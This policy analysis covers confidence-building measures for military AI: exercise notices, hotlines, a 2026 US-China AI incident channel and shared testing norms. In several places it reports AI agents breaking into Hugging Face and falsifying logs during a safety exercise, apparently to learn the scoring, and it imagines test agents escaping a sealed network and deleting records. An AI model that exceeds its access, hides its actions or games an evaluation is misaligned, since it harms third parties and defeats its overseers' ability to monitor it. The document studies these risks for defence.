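| Field and sample entry | What the entry gives away | Could the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of system:** 60 uncrewed boats, each 12 metres long, 20 of them armed | How many boats the navy can put to sea at once | The number, by satellite and radar, but not weapons inside closed hulls |
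| **Role:** escorting a convoy and surrounding an intruder | A tactic the navy thinks worth practising | Partly, by watching the boats' movements |
| **Level of human control:** boats steer themselves; an officer ashore approves each shot | That firing depends on a link to shore, which an enemy could jam | No |
| **Area:** a box 40 by 60 nautical miles, with the coordinates of its corners | Where to send a spy ship, and roughly where the shore station is | Yes |
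| **Dates:** 4 to 11 May, valid for a delay of up to four days | When to send the spy ship | Yes |
| **Contact point:** a duty officer, with a telephone number and radio channel | Very little | Yes, by calling |

A competent rival would learn most of what the notice reveals anyway once the exercise began. The main drawback is that the notice gives the rival time to prepare, which was China's objection to launch notices. Naming a wide area and giving short notice reduce this advantage. The Vienna Document's 42 days suit armies that move by rail, but 14 days would probably be enough for boats, and the navy would be less likely to change its software between the notice and the exercise.

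The dates are useful because a rival that sees the boats still at sea on 20 May knows that something has changed, as Belarus's neighbours did in February 2022. The rival can then ask the contact point, provided the officer on duty knows about the exercise and is allowed to answer. The channels and centres that carry such messages need their own rules.

A rival would most like to know about human control, but this is also the entry it can trust least. Every navy has a reason to write that an officer approves each shot, whether or not this is true. Even if the entry is accurate, the crew could change the setting an hour later. Players in RAND's 2020 wargame made this kind of change to show resolve. An admission that the boats may fire without approval would be more believable because it makes the owner look worse, but few governments would volunteer it.

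Keeping the field could still be worthwhile. A government that put a false statement in writing would suffer diplomatically if an accident later exposed it, and officers who had to fill in the form would at least have to find out the answer. But a rival that catches one false entry may stop believing the rest, including the dates and the area, which are the parts that prevent accidents. The field should probably be optional, with a promise beside it about behaviour that a rival's radar could check, such as that the boats will stay at least two miles from foreign ships.

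The form could also ask what a boat will do when it loses contact with shore, such as stop, circle or return to port. A navy could fairly object that an enemy who knew this might jam the link and seize a boat that had stopped. In an unarmed peacetime exercise, however, the information would let a rival captain who saw a boat circling silently at night know that it was following its instructions.

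### A yearly exchange on doctrine and weapons reviews

Radar cannot detect software that advises commanders, so states would have to describe it to each other in general terms. A yearly exchange would suit this. The United States and China could start without a new agreement, because the policy annex of their 2014 memorandum already covers new strategy documents.

The simplest thing states could share is written doctrine, which sets out what a military allows AI to do, who may approve its use and when a person must step in. Sharing it gives away little, since governments publish much of it and can keep tactics in secret annexes. A rival can check that the document is genuine by comparing it with training manuals, speeches and military journals, though it can't check whether units follow it. The comparison is still worth making, because a promise to keep people involved in decisions is hard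 to believe when the army's own officers openly write about removing them.

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to examine whether a new weapon would break international law. Russia and China are parties, and the United States, which is not, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States could tell each other which office carries out the review, at what stage, whether both engineers and lawyers take part, and whether a software update requires a new one.

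Answers to these questions would reveal how long a new weapon takes to reach the forces, and possibly which office a spy should target. A rival could confirm that the office exists and perhaps meet its staff, but could not confirm that it ever rejects a system. Governments might add yearly totals, for instance 40 systems reviewed, six sent back and one rejected. The totals would reveal the pace of a programme, and outsiders could not verify them, though a state that reported no rejections for ten years would give its rivals reason to doubt its reviews. Details of how each side tests its systems are more sensitive.

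Spending figures would be the least reliable item. The Vienna Document asks for states' best estimates of military research spending, but a government would struggle to separate AI from the rest of its software budget, and companies pay for much of the development themselves. Two honest states using different definitions could report figures ten times apart, and each might conclude the other was hiding something. A list of new AI-equipped weapons entering service would be more useful. It would disclose some plans a year or so early, but rivals could later check it against what they saw at parades and on exercises.

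## What would a hotline for AI incidents need in order to work?

Unlike advance notices, hotlines are for events that nobody planned. Governments have set them up since 1963, and they have seldom failed because of faulty equipment. More often, leaders have declined to answer or kept quiet about an embarrassing accident. In September 2026, the United States and China promised each other a hotline for AI incidents. Such a line has a further difficulty, because the government that should give the warning may not know that anything has happened.

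### Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. Khrushchev announced the final settlement over Radio Moscow, which was faster than sending it through diplomats. The hotline that the two governments opened in August 1963 used teleprinters because its designers preferred text to speech, which gives leaders less time to think and translators less time to get the words right. Operators tested the line every hour.

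The line was first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, in what Israel called a mistake. The US Navy launched carrier aircraft to help the ship. The Soviets could watch the planes, so President Johnson told Moscow where they were going and why, to keep Soviet ships nearby from mistaking the launch for an American entry into the war.

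The line was less useful in disputes about intentions. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used it to protest. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, though Soviet forces had just killed its leader. Carter said publicly that Brezhnev was not telling the truth.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

A hotline gives governments a way to report an accident but does not oblige them to. The United States and the Soviet Union added that obligation in a September 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Under Article 2, each side must tell the other at once about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must try to disarm or destroy it. Article 3 requires each side to warn the other when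 its early-warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference, if this could lead to nuclear war. Article 5 lets either side ask about other unexplained nuclear incidents.

The agreement is a good model for AI because it covers both a government whose weapon has gone astray and one that sees something it cannot explain. Its weakness is that each government decides whether its own accidents meet the condition about the risk of war.

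A government whose AI misbehaves could easily reason that there is no risk to report if its own officers catch the error in time. Governments could have argued the same after two Cold War false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning centre in Colorado, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found nothing. Brezhnev sent Carter a worried message after newspapers reported the alarm, and Washington dismissed it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The outside world did not hear of it until the 1990s.

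A warning can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off Norway, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. It was a research rocket that Norway had told Russia about weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

### The risk reduction centres and the message of October 2016

Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the next year in the US State Department and the Russian defence ministry. Staff at the centers work day and night, exchanging notices in fixed formats. These include missile launch notices, which have continued after New START ended. That treaty alone produced more than 25,000 messages. Because messages are so common, sending one has no political meaning, and staff at both ends know what to do with it.

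In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin extended the system to cyber incidents. They linked the two countries' computer emergency teams, let the centres relay questions about cyber incidents, and set up a telephone line between the White House's cyber coordinator and a senior Kremlin official.

The United States first used the centres for a serious cyber complaint on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election. It told Russia to stop interfering with the election and warned that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace. Russia's reply was noncommittal. American officials later said they had seen no tampering with the vote count, but Russia may never have planned any. The channel was meant to clear up misunderstandings, but this was not one, because Washington had publicly accused Russia more than three weeks earlier. The channel got the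 message to the right people quickly, but it could do no more with an accusation that Russia intended to deny.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

In 1998 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called a targeting error. President Clinton telephoned to apologise, but President Jiang Zemin did not take the call until a week after the bombing.

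On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not answer. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days, until Washington said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing.

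A telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries followed in 2008. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China called off talks between regional commanders, talks between defence officials, and maritime safety meetings. UA.News attributes the cancellation of the maritime meetings to her visit. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart that day. China refused, saying the American use of force had not created a suitable atmosphere for talks.

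Chinese officials have long argued that safety arrangements would encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer. A government that thinks this way has reason not to answer, and may benefit from leaving the Americans worried. That probably explains the refusals Beijing announced in 2022 and 2023. Its silence in 2001 looks more like slowness, since Chinese officials may have had nothing to say until the leadership settled on a position.

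China has taken some calls in tense periods. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese commanders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Li took both calls. He had a reason to want the information, and Milley did not ask him to concede anything in either call.

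A government is most likely to use a hotline when the message explains something it can already see or fears, and when duty staff can receive the message without a political decision. A hotline for AI incidents should be able to deliver a written message even when the recipient's leaders refuse to talk.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to the Chinese text of the results, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides will hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" about risks and benefits, meeting next in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes the same two promises but replaces "AI" with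 "SI", for super intelligence. President Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

The difference may not matter, since both governments seem to mean the same technology. But an official who took "super intelligence" literally could decide that an ordinary drone program or chatbot fell outside the agreement. It would be better for the channel's text to describe the systems it covers than to use either label.

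The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This appears in a separate paragraph after the eight numbered results, and the text does not connect it with AI. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), called the Chinese statement light on details.

Finance and trade officials are in charge of the AI talks between the United States and China. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that the first dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Diplomats and security officials from the two governments had already held an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden,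 but it produced no channel.

Putting the talks under trade gives them a regular schedule and two powerful sponsors, but it also ties them to a relationship that often breaks down. The Associated Press reported that the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months. If a tariff fight ended the consultations, the AI channel could end too, much as the maritime safety talks stopped in 2022 over Taiwan.

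Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *美財政部長：美國和中國啓動新一輪人工智能對話* (2026). So the channel did not yet exist seven weeks after the summit. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

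Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The main AI result was a spoken understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The US-China AI dialogue was to follow separately. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), reported that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November and were still preparing it under the trade consultations.

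Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support, according to the American broadcaster VOA. If so, the remaining details have to be ones that both bureaucracies can accept without new concessions from their leaders, as most of them are.

### What counts as an incident?

In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether the text would define an incident as a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings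 Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The choice between these tests would decide whether most of the events of 2026 qualified. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The table applies both tests to these two cases and two others, assuming in each case that the victim was in the rival country.

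| Event | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a health data portal | Yes | Only if it damaged or exposed important data |
| A chatbot wrongly reports nuclear parts on a Chinese ship, and officials stop the boarding | No | No |
| An armed autonomous boat fires on a foreign ship by mistake | No | Yes |

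Neither test covers all four. The harm test is also hard to apply early, when a warning is most useful, because nobody yet knows how much damage an intruder will do. The access test lets in many trivial cases, but the risk reduction centres show that duty staff can handle thousands of short messages if the format is simple.

Two thresholds would probably work better than one. Duty staff would notify each other of any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a network in the other country, and of any unintended use of force by an autonomous system. Leaders would hear only about the gravest cases. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. A government should have to give notice once it has good reason to suspect such an incident, because confirmation can take weeks.

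Sisson also distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government will not announce its own attack. It might report criminals who used AI to attack the other country from its territory, but it would have to admit that it had failed to stop them.

The hotline should probably not cover the false report about the Chinese ship. If it covered every bad piece of AI analysis, militaries would have to admit their mistakes to a rival, and none would do so.

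### What the July intrusion shows about delay

Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, at least four days after Hugging Face knew about the attack.

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Deadlines in such rules usually run from the moment of discovery, so a 24-hour deadline would have changed little in July. The rules would also have to require companies to monitor what their agents do outside the test and to keep records that the agents cannot alter.

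Existing reporting laws would not reliably get information about AI incidents to a hotline. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Its definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an agent that read files on a foreign server. The report would also go to the state government rather than to the federal duty officer who could contact Beijing. China has had a shorter deadline since November 2025, when it began requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious breach of their networks within one hour. But this rule applies to the victim of an intrusion, so it would not require a Chinese laboratory to report that its agents had broken into someone else's system.

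METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded in August that the July attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the exercise's scoring worked. No defender watching hundreds of coordinated logins would have guessed that. The Straits Times reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, imagined agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and saw no clear way for either government to assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. Australia had little reason to suspect that its closest ally was attacking its health service, but Beijing would start by suspecting a deliberate American attack.

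### Staff, secrets and the military

Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. The staff would have to understand server logs and have the authority to respond at any hour. A treasury secretary's office can sponsor the channel but is a poor place to run it. The American risk reduction centre is a better place, because it is already staffed around the clock and has carried cyber messages since 2013. China has no equivalent centre shared with the United States, and would have to choose among the ministry that runs the trade talks, its internet regulator and its military.

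Each message reveals sensitive information. A government that reports its company's runaway agent reveals what the agent can do and perhaps an unpublished software flaw that it used, which the country's own spies may rely on. A victim's message reveals which intrusions the victim can detect and which of its networks were weak. Triolo told VOA that the channel might stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

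A short standard form would limit how much sensitive information a government reveals when it reports an incident. The sender could give the time, the network addresses involved, the kind of system affected, whether the activity is continuing, and what it wants the other side to do. It would not need to name the victim, the model or the flaw. Both governments could also promise not to publish a notice or treat it as an admission of legal responsibility. The American and Soviet navies had a similar custom of keeping incident reports apart from diplomatic protests.

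The military needs its own connection, as the Norwegian rocket incident shows. If trade officials run the AI desk, a fleet commander who has gone on alert over an intrusion may never see the explanation. One clause in the planned memorandum between the two militaries could fix this by requiring each AI desk to copy its notices to a duty officer in its own defence ministry, who could then talk to their counterpart.

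### An imagined intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents on hacking exercises, inside what its staff believe is a sealed network. At noon on a Friday in Washington, which is one o'clock on Saturday morning in Beijing, some of the agents escape the network and enter the systems of a container port in southern China. The port's fuel depot also supplies the Chinese navy, and an American aircraft carrier is exercising with the Philippines a few hundred miles away.

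By the third hour the port's cranes have stopped, because the agents have overloaded the scheduling database. Engineers find hundreds of logins from rented servers in the United States, and gaps where someone has deleted records. They report the breach within the hour, as Chinese rules require. Soon afterwards the navy learns that the intruder has read its fuel accounts. The many logins and deleted records look like the work of a large organisation with something to hide. Naval staff who know a carrier is nearby have reason to suspect preparation for an attack.

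At this point nobody in the US government knows about the incident, and the company thinks its exercise is going well, so the first message has to come from China. Without a channel, Beijing might raise the fleet's readiness or send its own hackers into the American servers to shut them down. Washington would then see a Chinese attack on an American company without knowing the cause.

With a channel, the Chinese desk can send the form in the fifth hour. Some Chinese officials will object that listing the addresses reveals to a possible attacker which logins the port has found. They could send only a few addresses, which is enough for the Americans to identify the source.

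It is now five o'clock on Friday afternoon in Washington, so the channel would fail if it had no night shift. The American desk acknowledges the message within minutes and says when it will write again. It should not deny anything yet, since the intruder might be an American spy agency, and the desk may not be allowed to know. It asks the agencies whether the activity is theirs, and asks the firm that rents out the servers who the customer is. If the law requires such firms to keep someone on call, the firm can answer in perhaps an hour. Otherwise, the desk may not reach anyone there that evening.

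In the seventh hour, the AI company stops the exercise. Chinese engineers can see the logins at the port stop within minutes. An hour later, the United States sends its second message, saying that a private company's test caused the intrusion, that no government agency ordered it, and that the company has shut it down. The message also lists the remaining addresses and any programs the agents may have left on the port's machines, so that the engineers can remove them. The port can use this list even if Beijing doesn't accept the explanation. Whether a rival has reason to believe the message is a separate problem.

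During an incident, the two militaries need to talk. An American officer might tell a Chinese counterpart that a carrier is continuing its announced exercise and will come no closer to the coast that weekend. Chinese radar and satellites can confirm this, as the Soviets could track American carrier planes in 1967. If the Chinese officer declines the call, as happened in 2023, the American should send the same message in writing.

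By the end of the first day, the Americans can send a fuller list of what the agents touched. Within a week, they might send a written account of the cause that leaves out the company's internal logs. China's foreign ministry will probably condemn the United States in public in the meantime, but the channel should keep running.

The reverse case is harder. Suppose AI agents shut down an American water utility. They run on a Chinese model that anyone can download, and an unknown customer operates them from rented servers in a third country. Beijing may know no more about this than Washington does. EconoTimes reports that Bessent said each side should be able to warn of serious incidents involving "its models". Under that wording, China would have to warn about a stranger's actions. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so Beijing is unlikely to accept such a duty. The duty to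 warn should fall on the governments with jurisdiction over the operator and the computers, because they can regulate them. The developer's government could still promise to answer technical questions, such as how to recognise the model's traffic.

Both governments could rehearse these cases before a real one occurs. A monthly exchange of test messages, including some at weekends, would quickly show whether anyone was there to receive them, and would reveal nothing about either side's AI.

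## Can rivals agree on testing norms without sharing their systems?

Militaries use testing and evaluation to find out whether an AI system works as intended, and under which conditions it fails, before something goes wrong. They usually keep the results secret because an enemy could exploit the failures they reveal. Yet rivals benefit when each other's systems are well tested. An American captain who meets a Chinese autonomous boat is safer if the Chinese navy tested it properly, and a Chinese captain has the same interest in American boats.

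### How a military tests an AI system

Suppose a navy wants an armed patrol boat that steers itself and fires only when an officer ashore approves. A careful navy would go through roughly these steps:

1. Officers and engineers write down what the boat is for, where it will operate and what it must never do, such as fire without approval.
2. Engineers run the software on recordings it has not seen before and count how often it takes a trawler for a warship.
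3. They put it through thousands of simulated encounters, including rare ones such as a jammed radio during a near collision.
4. The navy takes the boat to sea on a closed range, where glare, spray and worn parts cause problems that a simulator leaves out.
5. A separate team plays the enemy and tries to fool the boat with false radar echoes, odd paint or forged messages.
6. Ordinary crews operate it in a realistic exercise, which shows whether a tired officer reads the approval requests or just accepts them.
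7. A senior official decides whether to field the boat and within what limits. The navy then watches how it behaves in service and tests it again when the software, the waters or the enemy's methods change.

The number of trials limits how low a fault rate the navy can demonstrate. If each encounter independently has probability p of a fault, the chance of seeing no fault in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below one in 1,000, the navy needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a fault. For one in 100,000 it needs about 300,000, which is possible in a simulator but not at sea. The lower rate may matter because a navy with 200 boats that each meet five foreign vessels a month has 12,000 encounters a year, so a fault rate of one in 1,000 would produce about twelve faults a year. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real encounters, and a rival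 may behave in ways the testers did not anticipate.

A navy that publicizes how thoroughly it tests its boats will find it harder to persuade a rival that a stray shot was an accident.

### Would shared methods make a rival's weapons better?

The main objection to sharing test methods is that testing is much of what turns a prototype into a usable weapon, and the United States would want Chinese weapons to fail in a war. If American engineers explained how they find the conditions in which an autonomous boat confuses trawlers with warships, Chinese engineers could use the method to build boats that are better at finding American warships.

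*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) argues that work on performance and work on safety are separate. A language model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. Governments can therefore cooperate on safety without sharing research that improves performance. Commercial laboratories already publish safety research on this basis.

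Safety is harder to separate from capability in weapons than in chatbots. If an armed drone boat gets better at telling warships from trawlers, it is less likely to hit fishermen and also more effective at sinking warships. But a navy can also test whether the boat stays inside its assigned area, whether it stops when the radio link fails, and whether its crew can switch it off. These tests don't improve the boat's aim, so states could share them and keep tests of accuracy to themselves.

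Some risk would remain, because a commander who trusts his boats to obey will send out more of them. How much that matters depends on whether a government worries more about an accident in peacetime or about losing a war. A government that expects to fight soon will probably share very little.

### What Washington told Moscow about its nuclear locks

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, the coded locks on its nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it kept many of these weapons with its NATO allies' forces in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might try to fire one. President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements were legal.

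Kennedy decided on 6 June 1962 to buy locking devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (The White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The earliest devices were little more than locks on a weapon's control and firing systems. Later versions use encryption, and some can wreck the weapon without a nuclear explosion if someone tampers with it.

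The United States publicized the idea of locks on nuclear weapons but kept the engineering secret. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would do something similar. They did not share the circuits, the codes or the way a lock fitted into a warhead, which American law on atomic secrets protected. Soviet engineers could learn that such a lock was possible and what it should do, but they would have to design their own.

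It is much harder to establish whether the speech changed anything in Moscow. The Soviet Union had long controlled its weapons by storing many warheads under separate guard, apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Western specialists later described coded locks on Soviet missiles too. The order of events fits an American influence, but this evidence is circumstantial, and Soviet leaders who distrusted their own officers had reason enough to install locks without it.

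Even the formal agreement that followed in 1971, on nuclear accidents, did not require either side to disclose its safeguards. In Article 1, each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary". Moscow also could not tell whether the Americans used their safeguards as advertised. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, later wrote that the Air Force had set the launch codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denied. These codes were separate from the locks that Kennedy had ordered, but an outsider would have had the same difficulty checking either.

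Later governments found that help with nuclear weapon locks could alarm both the giver and the receiver. In the 1990s China asked for American help, and the Clinton administration reportedly refused for fear of giving away weapon designs. Pakistan reportedly worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons. Rivals would have similar suspicions about each other's AI testing software, so each side would probably insist on writing its own from a shared description.

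The locks also made it easier to deploy weapons. The National Security Archive notes that Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy had halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to allies in Europe until there were plans to install the locks. Better tests could likewise give militaries the confidence to field more autonomous systems. A rival would then face more of these systems, though each would be less dangerous.

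A lock on a nuclear weapon does one easily described job and works the same way in any weather, but a test that catches faults in one navy's AI-controlled boats may miss them in another's. The closest equivalent to the lock would be a simple mechanism outside the AI that blocks the boat's gun until a valid approval arrives. A government could explain that idea publicly without revealing the boat's software.

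### What states could share, from least to most sensitive

| What states share | Example | What a rival could gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | "We test every armed boat against a team playing the enemy" | Almost nothing |
| Joint tests on a civilian model | Both sides test the same publicly available chatbot | Some knowledge of how the other's testers work |
| Test procedures | The number of simulated encounters a boat must pass, and who signs the approval | Methods to copy, and a rough idea of how reliable the boats are |
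| Incident reports | "One of our boats turned the wrong way on 3 May because of a faulty update" | Evidence about a weakness, especially if the report explains the cause |
| Specific failure types | "Our software misses small boats in heavy rain" | A way to attack until the owner fixes it |

The order is approximate, since a vague incident report reveals less than a detailed procedure. It also matches how useful the items are fairly closely, because those that reveal least do least to reassure a rival.

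Sharing test procedures looks like the best compromise. Shoker and Reddie's 2023 proceedings suggest that states share their baseline tests and publish their policies for buying and approving AI systems. A state could disclose the minimum standard a system must meet, as makers of other safety-critical equipment do. A state unwilling to disclose that much could say which capabilities need extra approval, or just name the officials responsible. This information describes an organisation more than a machine, and a rival can check some of it, as it can with the offices that review new weapons.

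The workshop also recommended system cards, documents that describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of adversarial testing. Outsiders can read them without access to the model. For military systems, Shoker and colleagues want the cards to cover the risk that users will rely too heavily on the system, which could help others interpret an accident. Their example is a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone used in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as an autonomous weapon. Experts disagreed about whether it had acted alone.

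A rival has particular reason to distrust a system card. The card often describes the base model, while the version in service has had further training, and a military may want to overstate or understate what its model can do. The warnings would be the most useful part of a card for a military chatbot, since few governments invent weaknesses in their own equipment.

States could also describe general kinds of failure without revealing the defects of particular weapons. Shoker and colleagues discuss two naval disasters that illustrate this. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The commander of the nearby USS Sides had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but he kept quiet because he trusted the Vincennes's more advanced Aegis system over his own judgement. In 2017 confusion over new touchscreen controls contributed to a collision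 that killed ten sailors on the USS John S. McCain. American investigators published accounts of both. Any navy can learn from them that crews defer to advanced systems and get confused by unfamiliar controls, without learning how to attack an American ship.

Someone would have to collect reports of smaller incidents. In other industries, companies send reports to a trusted third party that removes the names, and workshop participants thought a similar body could do this for AI. Removing names would not hide the source if only two countries took part, because each would know that any report it had not written came from the other. A pool of twenty or thirty militaries would give more anonymity, though readers could still guess which one had lost an unusual drone.

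Joint tests on a civilian model avoid most of this. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a trial in which testers from several governments evaluated Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had published for anyone to download, to see how much differences in method changed the results. These were friendly governments, but rivals could follow the same procedure because it involves nobody's secrets.

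A joint test could examine the kind of error behind the false report about the Chinese ship. American and Chinese testers could write 1,000 fictional cargo manifests, mix in snippets of misleading intelligence, and ask a publicly available model whether each ship carries weapons parts. They would count the false alarms, then have the model rewrite its answers as formal reports and check whether readers catch fewer errors in the reports than in the original answers. Both governments would learn how to test for these errors, though neither would learn how often the other's own chatbots make them.

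States can run attack-testing as a shared exercise. Shoker and colleagues point to Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre, which drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. They suggest that UNIDIR could host a similar exercise for AI, but admit that even a simulation is hard to organise when trust is low.

American law would be another obstacle. Export rules restrict what citizens may tell foreigners about the technology of listed weapons, and Shoker and colleagues report that many laboratories avoid controlled information altogether when they test their models. A 1999 law also bars the Pentagon from military exchanges with China that would expose its laboratories or advanced capabilities to inappropriate Chinese access. Civilian institutes testing a civilian model would probably avoid both restrictions.

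It is less clear what would persuade the great powers to join. The workshop considered rewarding states that accept monitoring with access to shared testing facilities, and later to data. Participants recognised that data would be a weak incentive for countries that already have plenty, such as the United States and China. Those two would have to see the tests themselves as worthwhile.

### Does the American directive on autonomous weapons still hold?

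The best-known published procedure is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It first appeared in 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the current version in January 2023. Shoker and colleagues cite it as progress toward the kind of clarity they want.

Under the directive, trials must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for input. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times.

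Software is easy to update after an inspection. The rule on changes partly addresses this by requiring a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those officials approved. But the Pentagon judges what counts as substantial, and a rival would not see the change.

The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed craft or software that is not part of a weapon, so it would not have applied to the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo. It also exempts from senior review weapons that only defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones, and asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. According to Breaking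 Defense (2023), the revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process but no major new limits.

Publishing a procedure does not show whether anyone follows it. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking the Pentagon how it was carrying out its reviews and got no answer.

The 2023 version of the directive may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). In late July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the update was still pending and argued that the definitions needed tightening. It is unclear whether the Pentagon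 has since issued a new version. Until it publishes one, foreign governments can read the 2023 rules but cannot be confident that they still describe American practice.

In the memorandum, Trump wants the military to adopt AI faster, but he also requires that its systems be reliable and controllable and that agencies test them. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new directive is meant to account for AI's rapidly changing capabilities. An update could therefore keep the testing rules or loosen them.

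Meanwhile the Pentagon has become less open about its doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the department approved a new version in April 2026, which anticipates that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. Earlier editions appeared online, but the only one now available to the public dates from 2018. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that people remain involved in every critical decision. A Chinese planner would have to weigh that assurance knowing the new doctrine only from a news report.

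### What the multilateral texts ask for

Several groups of states have endorsed common language on military AI since 2023. The texts are all non-binding, and none requires a state to share its test results.

| Text | Support | What it contains on testing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
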